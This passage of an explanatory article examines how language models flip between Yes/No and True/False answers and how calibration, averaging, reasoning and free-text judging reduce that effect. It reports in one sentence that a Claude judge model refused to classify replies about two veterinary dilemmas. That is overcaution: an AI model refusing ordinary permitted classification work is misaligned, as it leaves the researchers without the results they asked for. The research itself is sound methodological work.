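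GPT-3.5 often changed its answer when responding to its own English paraphrase of a question. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the original and the paraphrase produced the same answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for two runs of the original, a gap too large for randomness alone to explain. For the women's bronze medal in 1988, the model named Brigitte Oertli in response to the original but Karin Dedler in response to the paraphrase.

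Part of the inconsistency came from the instruction rather than the material. In one task, the model answered yes or no to whether two sentences had the same meaning. Its answers agreed 89.5% of the time when it paraphrased only the instruction, and 78.4% when it paraphrased only the sentences. On a harder task with a complicated instruction, agreement was lower for a new instruction (64.0%) than for new sentences (86.7%). A test of label words changes only the instruction, so it can't reveal inconsistencies that depend on how the proposition is worded.

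Ohmer and colleagues argue that repeated errors are better evidence of a shared representation than repeated correct answers. A model could learn from English texts that a company is based in Berlin and learn the same fact separately from German texts. It is much less likely to pick up the same mistake twice, so if it names the same wrong city in both languages, both answers probably draw on the same stored information. GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its original answer was right, which suggests that some of its answers matched because it got each form right independently.

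This argument is weaker for yes/no questions because each has only one wrong answer. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20 of 100 true propositions under Yes/No and 20 under True/False. If the errors were unrelated, it would reject about 4 propositions both times. If the model knew 60 of the answers and guessed on the other 40 each time, it would reject about 10 both times. Eighteen shared errors would be much stronger evidence of a common cause.

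If a model makes the same errors with both label sets, the cause could be mistaken beliefs or a bias towards rejecting propositions. Testing false propositions helps to distinguish the two, because a model biased towards rejection would wrongly accept few of them, whereas mistaken beliefs should produce shared errors on both true and false propositions.

Even perfect agreement would not show that a model understands, because, as Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge, it could master each form separately. Their method therefore mainly provides evidence against understanding. A low flip rate rules out one kind of failure. It is more informative when the model also does well on both true and false propositions and on new wordings.

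### What standard is fair?

People's answers also depend on wording. In surveys, people tend to agree with statements, and they may answer differently when asked if something should be "forbidden" than when asked if it should be "not allowed", although the two mean the same thing. We don't usually conclude from this that they don't understand the word "forbidden". A respondent can therefore understand two near-synonyms and still answer slightly differently depending on which one is used, at least on matters of opinion.

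Models don't necessarily change their answers for the same reasons as people. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, on five wording and format effects known from survey research. No model showed the human pattern for all five. Every model also changed its answers in response to kinds of misspelling that don't affect people. For the questions about agreement, all three kinds of misspelling changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers more than the leading wording did.

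People who are sure of their opinions are less affected by wording, but in seven of the nine models they tested, Tjuatja and colleagues found no link between uncertainty about the original question and the size of the change. This conflicts with Huang's finding that flips cluster on dilemmas where a model is nearly undecided. The two studies used different models and measures, so a constant shift in log-odds may describe some models much better than others.

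Tjuatja and colleagues compared models with people indirectly, using the direction of effects in earlier surveys rather than giving their altered questions to people. Such surveys usually give each wording to a different group, so they can show that the average answer moved, but not how many individuals would have contradicted themselves. Asking the same person twice creates another problem, since people may remember their first answer, while a model in a new conversation has no access to it.

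Test conditions can also determine whether people or models do better. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), people did very well on difficult comprehension questions when they could reread the text, but their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and Falcon-180B-chat when they couldn't. The study raises the question of when we should expect models to give ideal answers and when we should expect human-like ones.

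The right standard for flips depends on the purpose of the test. If a model checks medical records or computer code, contradictory verdicts on the same fact mean that one is wrong, and the error matters even if a tired person might have made it too. The model should therefore flip no more often than the repeat-run baseline. If the test is meant to support a claim that the model lacks human-like understanding, its flip rate should be compared with that of competent people answering the same questions under similar conditions. None of the human studies described here measured that rate for Yes/No and True/False, so a model's flip rate alone can't show that it falls short of people.

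## Reducing the effect and reporting it

Anyone who relies on a model's yes/no answers will want fewer flips, whatever a flip shows about understanding. Several remedies exist, but each addresses only one cause. Hardly any researchers have tested them on flips between Yes/No and True/False, so most of the evidence comes from yes/no questions alone.

### Calibration

If a model favours "No" whatever the question, its log-odds should lean towards "No" even when the prompt contains no question. *Calibration* measures this lean and subtracts it:

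$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \ell_{\text{question}} - \ell_{\text{reference}}$$

In the invented Kilimanjaro example, the log-odds were 0.12 under Yes/No and −0.51 under True/False, so the verdicts were opposites. Suppose a researcher replaces the question with "N/A", keeps the rest of each prompt, and gets these probabilities:

| Label set | Affirmative answer after "N/A" | Negative answer after "N/A" | Reference log-odds | Log-odds for the question | Corrected log-odds |
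|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| True/False | 0.24 | 0.59 | −0.90 | −0.51 | 0.39 |

Both corrected values are positive, so the model's corrected answer affirms the proposition with either pair of words. The original answer flipped because the model's bias towards "False" was stronger than its bias towards "No".

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced this method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) for prompts that contain worked examples. As *RBCorr* explains, they put an item without content after the examples, averaged the label probabilities over three such items, and in effect divided the probabilities for each real question by that average, which is the same as subtracting the logarithms. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that later methods differ only in the reference, which can come from random words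 on the same subject or from the average over a batch of test questions. All these methods move the cut-off between accepting and rejecting.

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova compared two references in 16 open models. They used 2,100 general-knowledge questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", and 2,056 questions about a short description, such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" The correct answer was yes for half the questions in each set.

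Their generic correction uses the log-odds of Yes over No at the start of a text, with no prompt. Their dataset-specific correction uses the average log-odds on other questions from the same collection. They measured bias as the share of Yes answers minus the share of No answers. In the table, a negative percentage means the correction reversed the average bias. Accuracy changes are relative to the original accuracy.

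| Prompt and questions | Generic: bias left | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias left | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, general knowledge | −51% | −13.1% | −2% | +1.4% |
| No examples, descriptions | −36% | −6.1% | 9% | +2.1% |
| Two examples, general knowledge | 44% | +2.1% | 7% | +7.2% |
| Two examples, descriptions | −108% | −0.9% | −6% | +5.3% |

The generic correction did badly because the bias depends on the questions and the prompt. With no examples in the prompt, three of the four model families were biased towards Yes on general knowledge and towards No on the descriptions, so no single reference could correct both biases. A comparison of Yes/No with True/False therefore needs a separate reference for each label set, sentence form and printed order.

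The small bias left by the specific correction is weak evidence that the correction helps, because subtracting the average centres the log-odds on zero, which makes roughly half the answers Yes almost automatically. The accuracy gains are better evidence, but they are modest.

The method doesn't require an answer key, but the set should contain about as many true propositions as false ones. If 90% of the propositions are true and the log-odds average 2 on true ones and −2 on false ones, the overall average is 1.6. Subtracting this average would make the model reject every true proposition with log-odds below 1.6.

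In a poster about the same work, Bhatt and Ivanova report that the correction needs far fewer questions than the 80% of each collection they used. The poster's arithmetic is also safer to follow, because it subtracts the averages. The paper's text adds the correction term to Yes and subtracts it from No, which would double the average lean under the paper's formula.

Calibration can also make a right answer wrong. In the poster's example, "Sally pays salary to Harry. Is Sally Harry's boss?", the log-odds of Yes are 0.50. If the reference were 0.70, calibration would change the answer to No. Calibration also can't help much where a model's scores barely separate right from wrong propositions, as on the longer paths in Villuri and colleagues' ant task.

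*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* suggests that calibration could often remove the extreme leanings it found in current models. This is plausible, but the calibration results it cites are for models from 2021 to 2024. Many current services also hide the token probabilities that most of these calibration methods need.

### Averaging over label sets and printed orders

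Anyone can ask a question in several versions and average the answers, even without access to the model's probabilities. Averaging cancels a bias only if the bias favours accepting in some versions and rejecting in others.

Suppose a model's judgment alone would give a proposition log-odds of −0.3, a slight lean towards rejecting it. The model also has a pull of 0.5 towards the affirmative verdict, 0.4 towards the letter A and 0.1 towards the option printed first. If it answers with letters, the four versions come out like this:

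| Letter for yes | Printed first | Judgment | Verdict | Letter | Position | Log-odds of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| A | no | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| B | yes | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | no | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The average is +0.2, which counts as accepting the proposition even though the model's judgment is to reject it. Averaging leaves only the affirmative pull, because that pull has the same sign in every row. Huang's verdict attachment is what remains after this kind of averaging.

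Removing that pull requires also testing the opposite proposition. The model's judgment of it would be +0.3, so its four versions would average +0.8. Half the difference between the two averages, (0.2 − 0.8)/2, is −0.3, which is the model's judgment of the original proposition.

If a model were equally biased towards Yes and towards True, the bias would not cause flips between the two label sets, because it would push both answers in the same direction. A model with a low flip rate could therefore still have this bias.

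Preferences for real words are harder to cancel than preferences for letters, because "Yes" and "True" both mean accepting the statement. If a model has a pull of −0.6 under Yes/No and none under True/False, averaging the two still leaves a pull of −0.3. Making "No" mean "correct" in half the prompts would balance the words, but many models perform badly when the usual meanings are reversed.

Balanced questions can still recover a model's opinions fairly well. Huang estimated models' opinions from yes/no questions that used "approve" and "oppose" equally often and printed the answer options in each order equally often, then compared these estimates with decisions the models stated in their own words. Across 21 configurations, the median correlation was 0.87. The lowest was 0.70, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, which answered "no" so often that its answers varied little.

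### Reasoning before answering

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues found that instructing GPT-3.5 to solve the problem first nearly eliminated its drop on maths questions. Results on Huang's moral dilemmas are more mixed. The table shows $d$, the approve/oppose measure, with "yes" printed first. Negative values mean too many "no" answers.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
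| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | +0.11 |

The largest biases shrank, but some components remained. In Sonnet 4.6, the position term went from −0.13 to −0.02, while the word term stayed at about −0.15. Huang's software could use fewer than a third of the planned sets of replies from Sonnet 4.6 with maximum reasoning, though a more lenient reading of them also showed a clear change only in the position term. Luna's $d$ hardly changed, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

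A model may also not reason even when reasoning is turned on. At the "low" setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A finding that "reasoning made no difference" may therefore mean that the model didn't reason.

Song, Yu and Yoon concluded that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps before answering, tends to amplify the bias towards "no". But their bias score is relative to a choice between statements, so it can rise even if the model becomes less inclined to answer "no". This happens in their figures for questions outside each model's knowledge. The "lean" is accuracy on false propositions minus accuracy on true ones, and the bias scores can be calculated from the leans they report for the two formats.

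| Model | Yes/no lean, direct | Yes/no lean, step by step | Bias score, direct | Bias score, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Qwen's score rose even though its lean towards "no" fell slightly, because its lean towards the negative option in the choice of statements fell much more, from 0.26 to −0.03. Only Mistral and GPT-4o became more inclined to answer "no". The conflict with Huang is therefore smaller than the two conclusions suggest, but it remains.

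Reasoning can increase the bias, perhaps because a model treats missing evidence as evidence against the proposition. GPT-4o did this when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. It correctly answered "Yes" when it replied directly. When it reasoned first, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, said it knew of no widely available information about him attending, and answered "No".

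Reasoning may help most when the prompt contains everything needed to answer, as in a maths problem, and least when the model has to recall an obscure fact. For obscure facts, supplying a relevant text worked better than reasoning. Without step-by-step prompting, it reduced Llama's lean from 0.64 to 0.17 and Qwen's from 0.83 to 0.41.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

A more direct way to avoid bias towards an answer word is not to ask for one. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do in each dilemma, and told them not to answer with yes, no or a letter. A second model then classified each reply as breaking the dilemma's rule, following it, or making no clear commitment.

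Huang used two such judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family. Both classified 22,741 of the 23,035 replies, and they agreed on 99.3% of those. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to a course of action, so the judges never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply.

The Claude judge found no clear commitment in 124 replies (0.5%) and the GPT judge in 260 (1.1%). About half of the replies without an agreed commitment were about two veterinary dilemmas, and the Claude judge refused to classify them, so they aren't evidence that the models were undecided.

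The judges could have had their own biases, so Huang reversed the order of their options and replaced their labels with neutral ones. Neither change reversed any decision. Huang also classified 120 deliberately difficult replies without seeing the judges' answers, and agreed with the Claude judge on 87.9% and with the GPT judge on 78.3%. Nearly all the disagreement was again about commitment. Unclear replies therefore need their own category, and a person should check a sample of them.

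Judges agree more easily when each reply describes one of two distinct actions, so agreement may be lower for other kinds of question. For a factual test, the prompt could ask the model to state in one sentence which mountain is taller. If the model's Yes/No and True/False answers disagree, this sentence suggests which of them matches what the model would say without either pair of labels. It can't show whether the two answers agree, because it uses neither pair.

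### Clearer instructions

Pecher and colleagues argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from prompts that leave the task or the permitted answers unclear. Their comparison of bare and explicit prompts on multiple-choice tests supports this. After bare prompts, the label words often had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹.

Clear instructions sometimes made results worse. When models sorted news stories by topic, prompts with clear instructions gave lower accuracy than bare prompts, and in several cases the results also varied more between prompts. This happened mostly in models without instruction training. Adding two examples per class helped most consistently. Calibration did about as well in some tests, beating the examples by 1.5% on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, but it trailed them by 8% on news. Combining examples with calibration added little, which suggests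 they fix much the same problem.

Vague prompts can't explain all the effects of answer words, though. GPT-3.5's drop on maths questions and Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" both occurred with prompts that named the permitted answers. Pecher and colleagues also rewrote whole prompts rather than single words, and they didn't test yes/no questions. Clear instructions remove noise that would obscure a comparison of label words, but a model can still favour one of the words.

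Bhatt and Ivanova found that giving one Yes example and one No example reduced bias in three of their four model families. A comparison of label sets must use examples with the same propositions in the same order, changing only the answer words.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test and to distinguish a shift towards one answer from random change. The entries below use the earlier fictional model, whose answers flipped in only one direction, and add some details.

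| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Full text for both label sets, including any system instructions |
| Label sets and printed orders | Yes/No and True/False; affirmative word first for half the propositions, the same half with both sets |
| Item balance | 200 true and 200 false propositions, none negated |
| Repeat-run baseline | 4% for Yes/No and 6% for True/False, from three runs each |
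| Flips by direction | 60 of 400 (15%): 60 towards acceptance, none towards rejection |
| Accuracy for each label set | Yes/No: 75% on true and 95% on false propositions; True/False: 90% and 80% |
| Invalid answers | None with either label set |
| Model and settings | Exact version, dates, temperature, reasoning setting and reasoning tokens used |
| Corrections | None |

If the researcher calibrates or averages the answers, the uncorrected results also belong in the report, because they are what an ordinary user would get.

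The dates matter because a model can change while its name stays the same. Huang compared replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. One measure of its preference for a printed position roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while its yes/no bias was −0.273 both times. At the "low" setting, its reasoning fell from 279 characters to none. Anyone adding new answers to an older set should first rerun some of the old prompts.

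Researchers should also report how they accessed the model. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line tool, by default, added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to each question. Some models tested through such tools formatted their answers less reliably. For Haiku 4.5 with thinking off, the share of readable answers differed by 41 percentage points between the command-line replies and the direct ones collected later, though the time between the two collections may explain some of that difference.
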